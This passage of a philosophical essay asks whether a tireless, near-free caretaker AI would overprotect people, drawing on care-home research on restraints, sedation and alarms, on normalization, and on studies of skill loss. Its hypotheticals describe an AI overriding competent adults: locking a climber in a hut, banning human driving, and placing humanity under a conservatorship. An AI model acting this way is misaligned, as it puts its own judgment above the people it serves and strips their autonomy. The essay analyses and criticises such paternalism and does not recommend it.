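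AI developers already have rules on this, but they wrote them for assistants that mostly help, warn or refuse, not for a caretaker that can lock doors. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models tells Claude to weigh a person's welfare against their autonomy when they want help with a legal activity that is dangerous only to them, and generally to err on the side of autonomy. Users can also ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal struggles, unless there are signs of risk.

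The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell the company's models to consider users' long-term wellbeing without being overly paternalistic. If a conversation seems to be leading a user away from her broader goals, the model should point this out briefly and respectfully. Once she understands the concern, it should respect her decision.

Both companies would presumably want a model to tell the climber about the one-in-fifty risk and then help her plan the route, but for slightly different reasons. OpenAI's rule is closer to Groll's account because it treats her decision as final. Anthropic's has the model weigh her autonomy against her welfare, so a serious enough danger could presumably outweigh her autonomy. That is closer to Cholbi's view that a large enough benefit can justify paternalism. Neither document says that a model would be entitled to obedience because it knows better.

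An assistant can still overrule people in a small way by refusing to help. In his later paper, Groll describes Fatima, who is losing her hearing and wants to borrow her friend Rob's car to get to a very loud concert. Rob hides his keys. The keys are his, so he hasn't interfered with her property, but Groll thinks he has still wronged her. He argues that a competent adult has a right to be the only person who acts solely for her own good without anyone's authorisation. By that standard, a model that refused to plan the climb purely for the climber's sake would wrong her, even though she has no general claim to its help. If the model refused because its developer feared a lawsuit, she would still have no route plan, but on Groll's account nobody would have treated her paternalistically.

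## What changes if the carer never tires and costs almost nothing?

The AI that locked the climber in the hut did it for her sake. Human carers often lock doors for other reasons, such as short staffing, exhaustion, or worry that a resident's family will blame them for a fall. A caretaker AI would have no shifts to fill and would never get tired, and it isn't obvious whose blame it would fear. Experience of care homes is a poor guide to how a superintelligence would treat people if these pressures cause most of the overprotection in human care, but a much better one if most of it comes from concern for the person.

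### What restraint achieves

Physical restraints are devices that stop people from moving freely, such as bed rails, belts and chairs with a fixed table. Staff usually say they use them for safety. *Short-term effects of an educational intervention on physical restraint use*, which describes a Dutch trial, cites an earlier finding that 80 per cent of restrained residents were restrained to prevent falls and injuries.

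Safety is probably not the only reason homes restrain people, since the share they restrain varies so widely. *Evaluation of an evidence-based guidance on the reduction of physical restraints* reports that among 30 German homes with about 2,400 residents, the share under restraint ranged from 4 to 59 per cent, with an average of 26. Some homes take frailer people than others, but that seems unlikely to explain a fifteenfold difference.

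The best evidence on what restraint achieves comes from trials that tried to reduce it. Cochrane's *Interventions for preventing and reducing the use of physical restraints* (2023), a systematic review, covers 11 studies of 19,003 people in long-term care homes, whose average age was about 85. In four of the studies, the homes changed their policies and routines, typically training some staff as "champions" who helped the others to manage without restraints. These homes restrained 14 per cent fewer residents than the comparison homes, or 236 per 1,000 instead of 274. They restrained 46 per cent fewer with belts. The number of residents who fell hardly changed. The number taking drugs that modify behaviour also hardly changed, so staff had apparently not replaced physical restraints with drugs.

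If restraint doesn't prevent falls, it is clearly overprotection, because residents lose their freedom and gain nothing. It may even cause falls, since people who can't move about lose strength. But Cochrane rates the evidence on falls as low-certainty, and the homes freed only about 38 residents in every 1,000 from restraint. If a tenth of those 38 then had a fall that restraint would have prevented, about four more people per 1,000 would fall, and trials of this size could easily miss that. One study also found little or no difference in residents' quality of life, which advocates of the dignity of risk may find awkward. But the average across everyone in a home would barely change even if the 38 were much happier.

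In one further study, staff received an assessment of each resident's risk of falling, which seems to have made little or no difference to how many restraints they used. This is a single low-certainty study, but it gives some reason to doubt that better predictions alone would lead a home to unlock the door for residents judged safe. Staff may also need time. In the more successful programmes, managers relieved the champions of other duties.

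### Too few staff

Carers can also restrain people with drugs. Antipsychotics are meant for illnesses such as schizophrenia, but they also sedate people with dementia who wander or shout. They carry some risk of falls, further mental decline and death. *Staffing and Antipsychotic Medication Use in Nursing Homes and Neighborhood Deprivation* (Travers, Hade and colleagues, 2024) used 2019 data on 10,966 American nursing homes. On average, the homes physically restrained 0.2 per cent of their residents and gave antipsychotics to 14.5 per cent of long-stay residents who had none of three illnesses the drugs are approved to treat.

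Homes with less than 3 hours of nursing per resident per day gave the drugs to 17.1 per cent of residents in better-off neighbourhoods and 19.2 per cent in severely deprived ones. In homes with between 3 and 4.1 hours, the figures were 13.9 and 15.0 per cent. The data cover a single point in time, and homes that are short of staff may differ from other homes in many ways.

In *First, Do No Harm*, Lim, Moon and Park (2025) try to isolate the effect of staffing in nursing homes by using changes that came from outside the home, through local nurses' wages and states' minimum-staffing rules. They estimate that 15 more minutes of nursing per resident per day takes 1.51 residents per home off antipsychotics, or about 1.54 per cent of its residents. *The Hidden Cost of Staffing Shortages in Nursing Homes*, by Moon, Lim and Park, suggests that the incentive to sedate residents is strongest in urban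 and for-profit homes.

These figures may also explain why the problem persists. They imply a home of about 98 residents, where an extra 15 minutes each comes to 24.5 hours of nursing a day, or about 16 hours for each resident who comes off the drugs. The added time would help the other residents too, but a manager who looked only at the drugs would see two full shifts a day spent on one person. Federal regulators adopted a stricter staffing standard in 2024, which Lim and colleagues predicted would take 24,148 residents off antipsychotics, but a Texas court struck it down in April 2025. A caretaker AI could supply the 16 hours a day at almost no cost.

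Other studies show a less consistent link with staffing. Mukamel, Saliba and colleagues (2024), in *The Relationship between Nursing Home Staffing and Health Outcomes Revisited*, studied 11,261 American homes and used the staffing of nearby competing homes to isolate the effect. They found that antipsychotic use fell when a home had more nursing aides but rose when it had more registered nurses. By contrast, Chappell, Kirkham and Seitz, in *Association Between Long-Term Care Facility Staffing Levels and Antipsychotic Use*, found that homes with more registered nursing hours used fewer antipsychotics and that aides' hours made no difference, as HMP Global Learning Network reported.

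The evidence on physical restraint is no clearer. *Use of physical restraints on older adults in South Korean nursing homes* found more restraint in homes with poor working environments, but also in homes with more aides. *The Attitudes Towards the Use of Restraint and Restrictive Intervention*, a review, mentions a German study that found no link between low staffing and restraint. Staff shortages probably explain some overprotection, especially sedation, but a home with unlimited free labour might still restrain people if it kept its old habits.

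### Fear of blame

Some of those habits come from fear. Stephen, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Mobilisation Alarm Use in Hospitals and Alignment With Person‐Centred Practice*, interviewed 551 staff at ten Australian health services about movement alarms, which are usually pressure pads on a bed or chair that alert staff when someone who needs help walking starts to get up. The staff felt compelled to use the alarms, despite little evidence that they work, because they had too few colleagues and feared liability if a patient fell. One described confused patients who arrive overnight when nobody is free to stay near them: "That's when you probably throw an alarm on." The staff had some reason to defend the alarms, since all the wards used them heavily and the interviewers were also running a trial to remove them.

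*Developing Dignity of Risk Education* (Murray, Gillis and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 600 surveys from health workers in Nova Scotia. Most knew little or nothing about the dignity of risk but thought it at least moderately important. They named fear of liability, ageism, paternalistic attitudes and an excessive focus on safety as obstacles.

The blame that carers fear often comes from families and managers rather than the law. In *Nurses using physical restraints*, a nurse says that an incident report wouldn't worry her, but facing the patient's family would. In *Behavioral choices and enabling conditions for implementing independence-supportive care among nursing assistants*, a study from Hunan, China, nursing assistants worried about families' complaints, managers' criticism and fines.

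Fear of blame can also protect residents from restraint. In *Routinized violence*, a nurse, Carol, describes finding that an aide had belted a resident into a wheelchair. She objects because "it's my license on the line", and the researchers remark that she says little about the harm to the resident. She is afraid of allowing restraint because the law where she works restricts some forms of it.

American rules push hospitals towards movement alarms and nursing homes away from them. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, no longer pays hospitals the extra cost of treating injuries from falls on their wards. According to a trial record from UC Davis, there is strong evidence that alarms don't prevent falls in hospitals, yet more than a third of hospital patients have one. In nursing homes, the agency that runs Medicare regulates alarms as it does physical restraints. In *How Staff,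 Patients, Residents and Families Perceive Mobilisation Alarms for Preventing Falls*, Stephen, Pu and colleagues (2026) found reports of care homes giving up alarms from as early as 2011, but no such report from a hospital until 2021. This timing is consistent with the rules having an effect, although the homes said they were trying to restore residents' dignity.

A caretaker AI need not fear losing a licence, but it could still have the same bias. In *Assessing Older Adults' Decision-Making Capacity for Independent Living*, professionals explain that they concentrate on falls because falls are easy to measure. The harm of taking away someone's choices is hard to measure, and one of them says, "We don't have any equation for psychological risk." An AI trained on care homes' incident records would learn to avoid whatever staff write down, and staff don't file reports about walks that residents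 were kept from taking.

It is hard to tell how much overprotection comes from each cause, even in a single case. *The provision of person‐centred care for care home residents with stroke* describes a man who walked into his care home and later used a wheelchair. A relative thought the staff wheeled him about because it was quicker and they didn't want accidents. The staff thought he was likely to fall and couldn't judge for himself how to move around, and both accounts may have been true.

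### Thirty walks

Suppose thirty residents each want to walk for an hour every day with a carer beside them. That takes 30 carer-hours a day, while keeping them in with a locked door takes none. The homes that Travers and colleagues studied provided an average of 3.6 hours of nursing per resident per day, or 108 hours for thirty residents. The walks would use 28 per cent of those hours, and washing, dressing and feeding the residents would have to fit into the rest.

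Suppose that the walk is worth 10 to a resident, the expected harm from a fall is 2 when somebody holds her arm, and an hour of a carer's time costs 15 on the same scale. The walk's net value is 10 − 2 − 15 = −7, so the home locks the door and probably says it's for her safety. If the carer's time costs nothing, the net value is 10 − 2 = +8, and the home should let her go, even though the walk is no safer than before.

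This affects which option is least restrictive, meaning the one that provides the needed protection while limiting the person's freedom least. An escort restricts a resident less than a lock does, but carers can choose only among the options they can supply. If two people are looking after the whole home at night, the lock may be the least restrictive option they have. A carer with no marginal cost has many more options. It could walk beside the resident, follow fifty metres behind, grit the path, or wait indoors and come if she calls. The same locked door would therefore be harder to justify if an AI caretaker had locked it, because it couldn't cite short staffing as human carers often can.

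London and Heidari's *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) offers a model that shows how cheap help affects a person's freedom. It describes a person's life as *b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*), where *x* is the resources she has, *s* is the society she lives in, *c* is her own characteristics, such as strong legs, and *f* is the way she chooses to use her resources. What she manages to do and be is *b*, and her freedom is the set of all values of *b* she could reach by choosing differently. In one example, an older person can use a two-storey house as safe shelter while her legs are strong, but it may stop being safe as they weaken.

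The ninety-year-old woman who has fallen twice on her stairs already has fewer options than she once did. Her carers can forbid her to use the stairs, which leaves her with fewer still, or somebody can offer her an arm whenever she wants to go up, which lets her do most of what her legs no longer allow. Helping her is clearly better, but human help is expensive and least available when people are tired. *The Attitudes Towards the Use of Restraint and Restrictive Intervention* notes that staff apply many restraints outside normal working hours. An AI would be equally patient at any hour.

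### Unwatched hours

Scarcity also leaves residents some freedom, which they may appreciate more. If a woman gets 3.6 hours of nursing a day, nobody is attending to her in particular for the other 20.4. The real figure will vary, because one nurse can watch a whole lounge and some of the 3.6 hours goes on administration. But for most of the day she can take a second slice of cake, climb the stairs, or sit outside in the cold because she likes it. She can do so even if her carers never agreed to it, because they aren't there.

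Watching each of thirty residents round the clock would take 30 × 24 = 720 hours a day, nearly seven times the 108 hours the home has. A caretaker AI could provide that much supervision, but no home could hire enough staff to do it.

Suppose the home has forbidden the woman of ninety to use the stairs. She uses them ten times a day anyway, and a member of staff is there one time in twenty, so someone stops her about once every two days. A carer that was always present would stop her every time, and the same rule would then cost her the use of the upper floor. People who write rules for human staff presumably expect some breaches to go unnoticed, so an AI that enforced those rules perfectly would be stricter than they intended.

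Many roboticists want social robots to follow the norms of the people around them, and they propose asking experts or stakeholders which norms to include. Coggins and Steinert (2023), in *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*, object that the robots could then hold users to standards that somebody else chose for the users' own good. Their examples include a robot that ignores any command containing a swear word and a medical robot that orders people to lose weight. A human nurse who disapproved of swearing would probably still do what the patient asked. She would also get tired of arguing about his diet, whereas a machine could bring it up at every meal for the rest of his life.

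Until somebody grants the woman of ninety a right to use her stairs, the freedom she has comes from gaps in supervision, which don't depend on anyone's goodwill. One could object that a freedom that lasts only while nobody is looking isn't worth much. Perske wanted carers to let people take risks openly, and she would be better off with a recognised right than with careless supervision. Being unwatched is also dangerous, because somebody who falls in the bathroom at midnight may lie there until breakfast. These are good reasons to want better rules and a bell within reach, but they don't remove her need for the gaps in the meantime.

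### What monitoring has done so far

Carers may also let people do more when they can watch them. One of the nursing assistants in Hunan was happy for residents to practise tasks they could manage, so long as they stayed "within my sight". The assistants restricted residents more when they didn't think they could manage the risk. By that logic, a carer that could always see the residents might rarely need to say no.

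Monitoring has not clearly had this effect in practice. *Physical Restraint Use in Nursing Homes*, a scoping review, cites a study that found no significant link between surveillance technology and restraint. The alarms covered in the 2026 review by Stephen and colleagues are a crude form of monitoring. The review mentions nursing homes where between 21 and 75 per cent of residents had one before the staff decided to cut back. It also describes research at 57 American hospitals in which the use of alarms followed the custom of the ward rather than the patient's risk of falling.

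Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, tested what happens when staff take alarms away. Eighteen hospital wards in Melbourne began with their usual alarms. Pairs of wards then switched, in random order, to either reducing their alarms or trying to eliminate them. Hospital representatives had agreed beforehand that alarms would have to prevent at least 2 falls per 1,000 patient-days to be worth their costs.

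Falls rose by an estimated 0.22 per 1,000 patient-days on the wards that reduced alarms and by 0.90 on those told to eliminate them, though either rise could easily be chance. The trial narrowly ruled out an increase above the agreed limit for reduction, but not for elimination, where the true increase might have been as high as 3.68 per 1,000 patient-days. Staff also found it hard to stop using alarms, and the wards told to eliminate them had none in only 29 of 45 monthly records. Patients on those wards still reported that alarms disturbed their sleep less.

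Some patients find the alarms annoying, offensive and restrictive, while others find them reassuring, according to earlier research summarised in Stephen and colleagues' interview study. Care homes that gave up alarms worried that staff had been waiting for the noise instead of learning when each resident was likely to want the toilet. Wearable devices have had a better reception, but only in six small studies.

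A caretaker AI would avoid some of these failures. More than half of all alerts in one Australian study were false, and a nurse who wasn't already in the room took 65 seconds on average to arrive, by which time the patient may have fallen. Present technology makes watching cheap while help remains expensive, so the person being watched often gets only a voice telling her to sit down. If help were cheap too, a person or machine could be beside her before she stood up. That might prevent many falls, and it would remove much of the reason for telling her to stay in her chair.

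A carer that never tires would still not satisfy people who dislike being watched. How much an AI would need to monitor depends on its task. To predict which residents will fall, it needs data on how they slept, what they have drunk and how steadily they are walking that day, but to catch someone who stumbles, it only needs a sensor that detects the stumble. The principle of choosing the least restrictive option can apply to monitoring as well as to locks. By that standard, an AI that could always arrive in time to help would have a weak justification for tracking whether a resident eats cake.

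### Aims and capacity

Whether an AI with free labour would unlock the door depends on its objective. An AI that counted only injuries would ignore the 10 that the accompanied walk is worth to the resident. It would value the walk at −2 and the locked door at 0, so it would keep the door locked however many carers it could supply. An escort makes the walk safer, but staying indoors removes the risk of a fall on the pavement altogether.

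So the argument that a tireless carer would overprotect less works only if the AI cares whether people get to live as they want. Some writers on care machines and assistive AI would build this in. London and Heidari count a system as assistance only if it helps the person advance the plans that matter to her, so keeping a woman safe in a chair she wants to leave would not qualify. They also think everyone has a right to a basic minimum in each of several areas of life, so they don't simply rank autonomy above safety. They reject the idea that every part of a person's life can be measured on a single scale. If some time alone belongs to that minimum, an AI could not take all of it away to reduce falls, even if doing so raised the person's total on such a scale.

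An AI with enough attention to accompany thirty people wherever they go also has enough to supervise them all day, whatever it was built to want. In a human care home, even a resident whose manager would like to control everything has most of the day to herself, because the manager can't afford the staff to stop her. Under a caretaker AI, she would have that time only if the AI decided she should. A benevolent AI might well decide that, and often would if it understood people.

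## Does the argument survive if everyone is protected alike?

Two of Perske's four grounds, fair share and standing, depend on comparing people under care with other people. If a caretaker AI protected all of humanity, there would be no unprotected people to compare anyone with or to think less of anyone.

### The normalization principle

The comparison comes from the normalization principle, which Nirje (1969) set out for American readers in *The Normalization Principle and Its Human Management Implications*. He argued that all people with intellectual disabilities, however severe the disability, should have patterns and conditions of everyday life "as close as possible to the norms and patterns of the mainstream of society". Wolfensberger (1972), in *The Principle of Normalization in Human Services*, credits the idea to Bank-Mikkelsen, the head of the Danish service, who helped to write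 it into a 1959 Danish law. Wolfensberger says that most people working in the field had never heard the word "normalization" before about 1969.

Nirje explains the principle through ordinary routines. A disabled person should not have to go to bed earlier than his peers or his younger siblings, or too early because the home is short of staff. He should live in one place and work in another, as most people do. Nirje also thinks it wrong to house disabled adults with children, because this constantly reminds the adults that they are different from other adults. Hospitals, schools and hostels for disabled people should meet the same standards as those for ordinary citizens. The special fire escapes in Perske's article broke this rule.

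According to Nirje, the principle is useful in every society and adapts when society changes. This meant he didn't have to say what a good life contains, which would have been difficult and probably presumptuous. But it also means that the principle sets no standard of its own. Under the principle, a nine o'clock bedtime is wrong if the neighbours stay up until eleven, but unobjectionable if they all go to bed at nine too.

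### When nobody is left out

Suppose we could measure ordinary risk, and a care home allows its residents 2 units while their neighbours have 10, leaving the residents 8 units short of a fair share. The home can remove the shortfall by allowing them 10. A caretaker AI can also remove it by cutting everybody else to 2. Philosophers call the second remedy levelling down, and it is a long-standing problem for people who care only about equality, because it removes the shortfall without making anyone better off.

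Some people might still gain from equal protection. A man whose carers have for twenty years refused to let him take the bus might be pleased to see the AI refuse his doctor too. He would be no freer, but nobody could take the refusal as a judgment on people like him.

The argument about social standing also weakens if everyone is protected alike. Perske thought people seldom saw men and women with intellectual disabilities as courageous because carers had given them no chance to show courage. Nirje expected normal experiences to correct society's attitudes, because segregation breeds ignorance and prejudice. Later reformers went further with "social role valorization", which *Normalization* (Phillips, 2023) describes as a development of the normalization principle that tries to raise the value society places on disabled people. All this assumes that some people have low standing and that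 others could share their higher standing with them. If an AI stopped everyone from searching the frozen woods for a lost boy, it would not make Ray and Elmer look any less capable than the staff.

So both comparative grounds fail if the AI places the same restrictions on everyone, but they can still apply if it only holds everyone to the same rule. Suppose the AI forbids any walk with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious injury. On a certain hill path the chance is 1 in 5,000 for a fit man of thirty and 1 in 200 for a woman of ninety, so the rule allows him to walk there and forbids her. She again has neighbours who may do what she can't, and both of Perske's comparative complaints apply, although the second is weaker because the AI has measured her balance rather than assuming that old women fall.

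To remove the comparison, the AI would have to close the path to everyone because it is dangerous for some. That would treat people alike in the sense that matters here, but it would be a bad way to manage a hill path, and a caretaker that predicted risk well would have no reason to do it. An AI that protected everyone by one sensible rule would therefore probably still restrict old and disabled people more than others, and they could still use Perske's argument more or less as he wrote it. A fit man of thirty could not use it, because nobody would be restricted less than he is.

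### Comparisons that might replace the neighbours

He might compare himself with his great-grandparents, who drove their own cars and sailed their own boats at the risk of drowning. This comparison would matter to the first generation under the AI, who would remember what they used to do and might feel smaller for having lost it. But it doesn't show that people are owed the risks their ancestors took. His great-grandparents' own grandparents risked catching smallpox, and nobody wrongs children today by protecting them from it. To explain why he should be allowed the risks of sailing but not exposed to smallpox, he has to say what is good about sailing, and that reason doesn't depend on what his ancestors did. Nirje's principle wouldn't help him either, because it follows the norms of a person's own time.

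If everyone is protected alike, humans could still object to their inequality with the AI, but that objection would be about domination rather than unequal access to risk. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests and ends up placing the whole species under a conservatorship, the arrangement by which an American court hands a person's affairs to somebody else. Humans would then have a lower standing than the AI, even if they all had the same standing among themselves. But the AI wouldn't be keeping a larger share of risk for itself, since it has no wish to take the bus. It would have the power to decide whether the man takes it, and that power would be just as objectionable if the AI allowed him every risk he asked for.

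People also could not raise their standing with an AI the way Ray and Elmer raised theirs with the staff, because a superintelligence would have found the lost child before anyone set out to search.

The most promising comparison is between the life a person has and the life she could otherwise have had, which doesn't require comparing her with anyone else. If the AI keeps a woman from taking out her boat, she can point to the sailing she would otherwise be doing.

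The difficulty is deciding what "otherwise" means. Suppose her well-being would be 50 with no AI, 70 with a caretaker that cures her diseases and forbids her to sail, and 80 with an AI that cures her diseases and lets her sail. The caretaker leaves her 20 better off than she would be with no AI, which makes her complaint sound ungrateful, but 10 worse off than she would be with the more permissive AI. The second baseline seems right, because the caretaker could cure her without banning sailing. The cure therefore doesn't excuse the ban, just as treating a patient doesn't entitle a doctor to choose the patient's hobbies.

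This reply succeeds, but it changes the argument. Perske's disabled worker could complain about his modified machine simply because other workers used the ordinary one. He didn't have to show that the ordinary machine was good for him. The woman in the example can't make that comparison, so she needs a harder argument, either that sailing is worth more than the safety she gets in exchange or that the choice was hers whatever it was worth. Krook avoids any such weighing by assuming that no reward can compensate for a loss of autonomy. That would settle the matter if true, but it is a very strong assumption, and most people give up some autonomy for a salary.

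### Preparing for dangers that are gone

The argument from growth looks more likely to survive, since a person can fail to grow whether or not her neighbours do. But Perske's case for growth also depends on the outside world, because he wanted disabled people to be ready for "real risk in a real world". If an AI really had made the world safe, people would have little reason to practise dealing with danger.

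The insurance would still be worth something if the AI could fail, and universal protection would make such a failure worse. If a care home closes, its residents may be badly prepared for life outside, but they have relatives, neighbours and social workers who are not. If a caretaker AI stopped working after two generations, everybody would be badly prepared at once, and there would be nobody to ask for help. Care home residents can rely on skills that other people maintain by living ordinary lives, but a carer that protected everyone would leave nobody to maintain those skills.

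Another difference is that protection in Perske's cases had stopped an ability from forming. The young people in the Stockholm clubs had never learned to find their way across the city, because someone had always taken them. Most adults have already learned to cross cities, judge strangers and decide what to do about a pain in the chest. The danger for them is that protection would let those abilities fade, and the AI could then cite the loss as a reason for more protection.

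Suppose an AI bans human driving. A driver's skill starts at 100 and declines by 5 per cent a year without practice, and a licence requires 70. After seven years her skill is 100 × 0.95⁷ ≈ 69.8, so she fails the test. On the day of the ban she had an excellent case for being allowed to drive, but now the AI can truthfully say that she isn't fit to. The rate of decline is invented, and skills fade at very different rates, but a ban can create its own justification in this way if skill declines without practice and the standard stays fixed. The ban works by reducing the skill people have, whereas an AI that made pensions harder to understand would increase the skill they need.

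### What the nursing-home experiments found

The best-known evidence that protection can cause decline comes from a nursing home in Connecticut. In *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin suspected that many residents of institutions are in poor condition partly because they live in a "virtually decision-free environment". If so, giving them decisions to make should reverse some of the damage.

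The home's administrator called a meeting on each of two floors. She told the residents on one floor that they were responsible for themselves and gave each of them a plant to look after. She also let them make small choices, such as where to meet guests and which activities to do (*Mindfulness*, Harvard Magazine, 2010). On the other floor, she stressed that the staff were responsible for the residents, and gave these residents plants that the nurses watered. The residents with more responsibility became more alert and active than the others and had a greater sense of wellbeing.

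The experiment has serious limits. The entry *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* in the World Database of Happiness records that the researchers gave each treatment to one whole floor, so a kinder nurse on the fourth floor could have produced the same result. Only 45 people took part in the measurements, about half of those eligible.

Eighteen months later, Rodin and Langer reported that nurses still rated the residents given more responsibility as doing better, and that fewer of them had died (7 of 47, or 15 per cent, against 13 of 44, or 30 per cent). The difference in deaths made the study famous, and The Skeptic's *Hotels and houseplants* calls it the key finding. But the researchers had miscalculated, and they published a correction. It is quoted in McKnight's *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month’s LeadingAge conference?* as saying that the result is "only marginally significant"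 and that readers should treat it more cautiously. On a standard test, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about nine times in a hundred, even if we ignore the problem of the two floors. Few people noticed the correction. According to McKnight's, the psychologist James Coyne found that other scholarly works had cited the plant study 848 times and the correction six times.

Richard Schulz arranged for students to visit residents of a retirement home. Some residents decided when the visits would happen and how long they would last, some were only told when to expect the student, some got visits at random, and some got none. At first, the residents who could control or predict the visits did better than the rest. Schulz and Hanusa followed up two to three and a half years after the study began (*Long-term effects of control and predictability-enhancing interventions*, 1978)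 and found that the residents who had benefited declined steeply once the visits stopped, while the others stayed much the same.

This is weak evidence, since each group had only about ten people. A plausible explanation is that Langer and Rodin told people something lasting about themselves, whereas Schulz's residents controlled visits from a student who then left. If so, a carer who gives people control and later takes it away may leave them worse off than if they had never had it. An AI testing whether people do better with more freedom would have to be careful about how it ended the experiment.

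The two studies give some support to the idea that having decisions to make keeps old people well. They provide very little evidence about danger, because choices such as where to sit with a visitor carry almost no risk.

### Skill loss among people who use AI

The evidence closest to the driving example comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths on the screen. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared only examinations done without the AI, from the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer,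 fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

That is 60 fewer patients in every 1,000, although the true figure could plausibly be from 16 to 105. If these doctors lost that much skill in three months, the 5 per cent a year in the driving example is far too low.

It isn't certain that the doctors lost skill. The patients before and after may have differed, and the centres were doing many more colonoscopies by the end, so the doctors may have been busier. In the later period, they found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of the examinations where they had the AI, which is also below the original figure. Lost skill can't easily explain a decline in examinations where the AI was helping, so something else probably lowered both detection rates. The study justifies running a better one, but I would not rest the whole loop on it.

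Other studies concern abilities that are still forming, which brings them closer to Perske's cases. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on practice problems than students with none, but 17 per cent worse on an exam taken without it. A second version, which gave teacher-prepared hints instead of answers, improved practice results even more and did almost no harm to exam results. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar tool. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without.

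These results count against careless help more than against help in general. Krook predicts that people will gradually lose the ability to think critically, make decisions and look after each other, but he offers no measurements, and his argument assumes that the AI lets this happen. A caretaker that cared about people's abilities could behave like the second chatbot. It could also insist on practice, as airlines do with pilots who normally fly on autopilot.

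### Danger or only difficulty?

The students in Turkey learned because the problems were hard, even though no one's life depended on the answers. Pilots can safely learn to handle an engine failure in a simulator. If difficulty is what makes people grow, an AI could remove the danger from human life while supplying plenty of difficulty, and there would be little reason to object on the grounds of growth.

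Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI since the early 2000s, argues in *Free to Optimize* (2009) that strong help can weaken people in two ways. It can cut the link between what they choose and what happens to them, or they can come to rely on it so completely that they stop trying. Human helpers rarely cut that link, because they can't predict or steer another person's life closely enough, but some rich parents do create that kind of reliance by giving their children trust funds.

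Yudkowsky's example of the first involves money. An AI predicts that a man will earn $999,750 on his own, and gives him $250 to make sure he has at least a million. He can be said to have made 99.975 per cent of the money, or to have made no difference, because if he had been going to do nothing, the AI would have foreseen it and given him the whole million. Suppose instead that the AI gives him a million regardless, and he earns his $999,750 on top. It has given him 4,000 times as much, but every dollar he earns is now one he would not otherwise have had. Yudkowsky concludes that the second AI interferes less with his life.

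The same thing can happen to a designed challenge. Suppose an AI builds climbing routes and adjusts them so that everybody reaches the top seven times in ten, to keep people interested. A woman who trains all year succeeds seven times in ten, and so does her brother, who doesn't train. Her routes are harder than his, so she has become stronger, but getting stronger no longer helps her reach the top more often. On a mountain that doesn't change, training might take her from five successes in ten to eight.

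Yudkowsky's own suggestion is close to the mountain. An AI could give people a world with better rules, and keep those rules stable and simple enough to understand and use. He observes that people don't pray to gravity to spare their aeroplanes, because they know that gravity has no exceptions. One could imagine a rule that falls break legs but never necks. Climbers would know the rule and plan accordingly, and no one would be watching to decide whether a particular climber deserved to fall. A reader of the post objected that such rules might have to be so complicated that they would amount to a mind anyway. The rule about necks seems likely to have this problem.

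*Living By Your Own Strength*, a 2008 post cited here from a reader's summary, adds that people enjoy discovering things for themselves more than reading about them. It also argues that a richer civilisation could let people acquire new strengths where they now depend on tools they don't understand. Some readers replied that plenty of people enjoy neither discovering things nor acquiring strengths, and would rather buy a good bow than make a bad one.

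Bostrom takes the problem furthest in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which imagines technology that can do everything people now do, including their leisure activities. One remedy he discusses is artificial purpose, where people adopt goals that include doing the thing themselves. A golfer, for example, wants to get the ball into the hole with a club, so a machine that carried it there would not help her. People would still have to pursue such goals themselves however capable machines became. They can also choose the goals, which avoids one weakness of Nirje's evenings in Stockholm, where the leaders decided what the members would find difficult.

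A benevolent caretaker could therefore replace much of what growth seems to require, but it would have more trouble replacing the belief that something is at stake. Nirje's leaders pretended that someone had called them away, and the outing worked because the members believed it. An AI could likewise pretend that it would not come to the rescue, but Yudkowsky thinks we are entitled to want to actually steer our lives, not merely to believe that we do. If the AI is honest, everyone knows that help will arrive. A person who knows that nothing bad can happen can still be skilful, patient and determined, as in a game, but it is hard to see how she can be brave.

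An AI caretaker would have the most trouble reproducing the search for the lost boy. Ray and Elmer went into the woods because a ten-year-old was out there in the cold, not to develop themselves. An AI could hide an actor among the trees and let two teenagers find him, and they might learn just as much about searching. But to give them what Ray and Elmer had, it would need to leave a real child in real danger for longer than necessary, which a carer that wanted the child's welfare could not do.

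## What changes when the ward is all of humanity and the carer cannot be dismissed?

A ninety-year-old who uses her stairs risks breaking her own hip. Most risks in a care home are like this, so a carer who blocks the stairs has to justify it as being for her own good. A caretaker AI would also look after people who run laboratories, build weapons and start wars. Other people can die from the risks they take, so it would be misleading to describe these as risks that humanity takes with itself.

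### Risks to other people

Suppose a laboratory wants to make a flu virus spread more easily, and the virus has a one in a million chance of escaping and killing a billion people. The expected toll is 0.000001 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000 deaths, nearly all of people who have never heard of the laboratory. The climber's expected toll was 0.02 deaths, and she risked only her own life. The harm principle would therefore allow an AI to close the laboratory, or to stop a general who wants a war, and the dignity of risk would be no objection.

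If the world needs an AI guardian because of engineered pandemics, that is a reason for it to control certain laboratories, but not to control who climbs mountains. The AI would have even less justification than a government for restricting ordinary risks. A government can argue that injured climbers fill hospital beds and that rescuers die looking for them. An AI that sends drones and provides medicine at almost no cost can't make that argument. It could still point to the grief of the climber's friends, but if grief counted as harm to others, hardly any dangerous choice would be a person's own business.

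Protecting others is harder to distinguish from protecting people from themselves when a risk reaches everyone. Feinberg doesn't count damage as harm if the person freely consents to it, so a climber can consent to the risks of a climb. But eight billion people will never all consent to a shared risk. Power stations, new vaccines and ordinary driving all expose somebody who objects. If every risk of this kind justified a ban, the AI could stop most of modern life without being paternalistic, because it would be protecting people who hadn't consented.

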